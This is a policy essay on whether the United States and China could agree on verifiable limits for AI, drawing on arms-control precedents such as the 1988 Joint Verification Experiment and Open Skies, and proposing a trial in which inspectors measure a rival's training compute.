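A binding agreement is still possible. The United States and China have both accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans a whole class of weapons and lets international inspectors visit private chemical plants. The US Senate approved it in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. Negotiators had to protect companies' trade secrets and deal with chemicals that have both peaceful and military uses, two problems that AI inspectors would also face. The politics were much easier than they are for AI, because neither country's defence depended on poison gas.

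The United States and China also have a binding agreement on scientific cooperation from 1979. They were still able to renew it in December 2024, for five years and with new safeguards, but the American government said it now covered only basic research and would not help develop critical and emerging technologies, a category that includes AI.

The United States and the Soviet Union limited weapons that mattered to them. Their 1974 treaty banning nuclear tests above 150 kilotons is especially relevant because they disagreed for years about whether either side could measure the other's explosions well enough. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, scientists from each country used their own instruments to measure a blast at the other's test site. The two governments then agreed on new checks, and the treaty took effect in December 1990, 16 years after they signed it.

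*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes two other ways in which rivals limited what they had to reveal. In the early 1960s, the United States shared the basic design of locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries could fly over one another's territory, but only with approved sensors that produced images of an agreed sharpness, and the country being flown over could inspect the aircraft first.

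These examples suggest that rivals can accept inspection when it is limited to a narrow question. It is much easier to determine whether an explosion was larger than 150 kilotons than whether an AI model is safe. An AI agreement would have a better chance if its first promises were equally narrow. But critics could fairly object that the Open Skies treaty did not last, since the United States left it in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

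### Safety work that rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues base their case for joint work on verification and safety procedures, or protocols, on a comparison of four areas.

| Area | Example | Main danger | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing a training run used | An inspector learns about secure hardware, or a designer hides a flaw that allows cheating | Less difficult |
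| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments shape standards to suit their own companies | Less difficult |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing centre for safety research | A partner uses it to build dangerous systems | Harder |
| Evaluation | Testing a model's ability to hack | The test reveals secrets, or teaches a rival how to get more from its own models | Harder |

Verification research carries less risk because it usually confirms a developer's existing claim without improving the model. Engineers could also publish the designs and pay outsiders to look for hidden flaws. Protocols mostly contain what both sides already know. A common definition of an incident would be immediately useful, because the two governments have announced an incident channel but haven't published a definition of what counts as an incident.

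This creates a problem for Bessent's plan to compare testing practices. Tests for whether a model gives false answers should be fairly safe to discuss, but tests for hacking and weapons, the subjects he worries about most, are among the hardest for rivals to share. The officials might do better to compare when and how often companies run such tests, while keeping the questions secret.

Researchers in the two countries already work together. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American papers on AI safety, although most American papers have no foreign co-author. This evidence is limited because Bucknall and colleagues examine the dangers of cooperation more closely than the benefits, and because scientists who write papers together cannot promise access to a data centre.

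A small version of the 1988 experiment would test whether the United States and China can check each other's AI training. Each country could set aside one modest data centre and train an open model there, so that neither had to expose valuable weights. Visiting engineers from the other country would try to work out how much computing the training run had used and whether the chips had done anything else, while the hosts could try to fool them. If the visitors missed a hidden run even in a known building they had permission to inspect, both governments would know that the method was not ready for a treaty.
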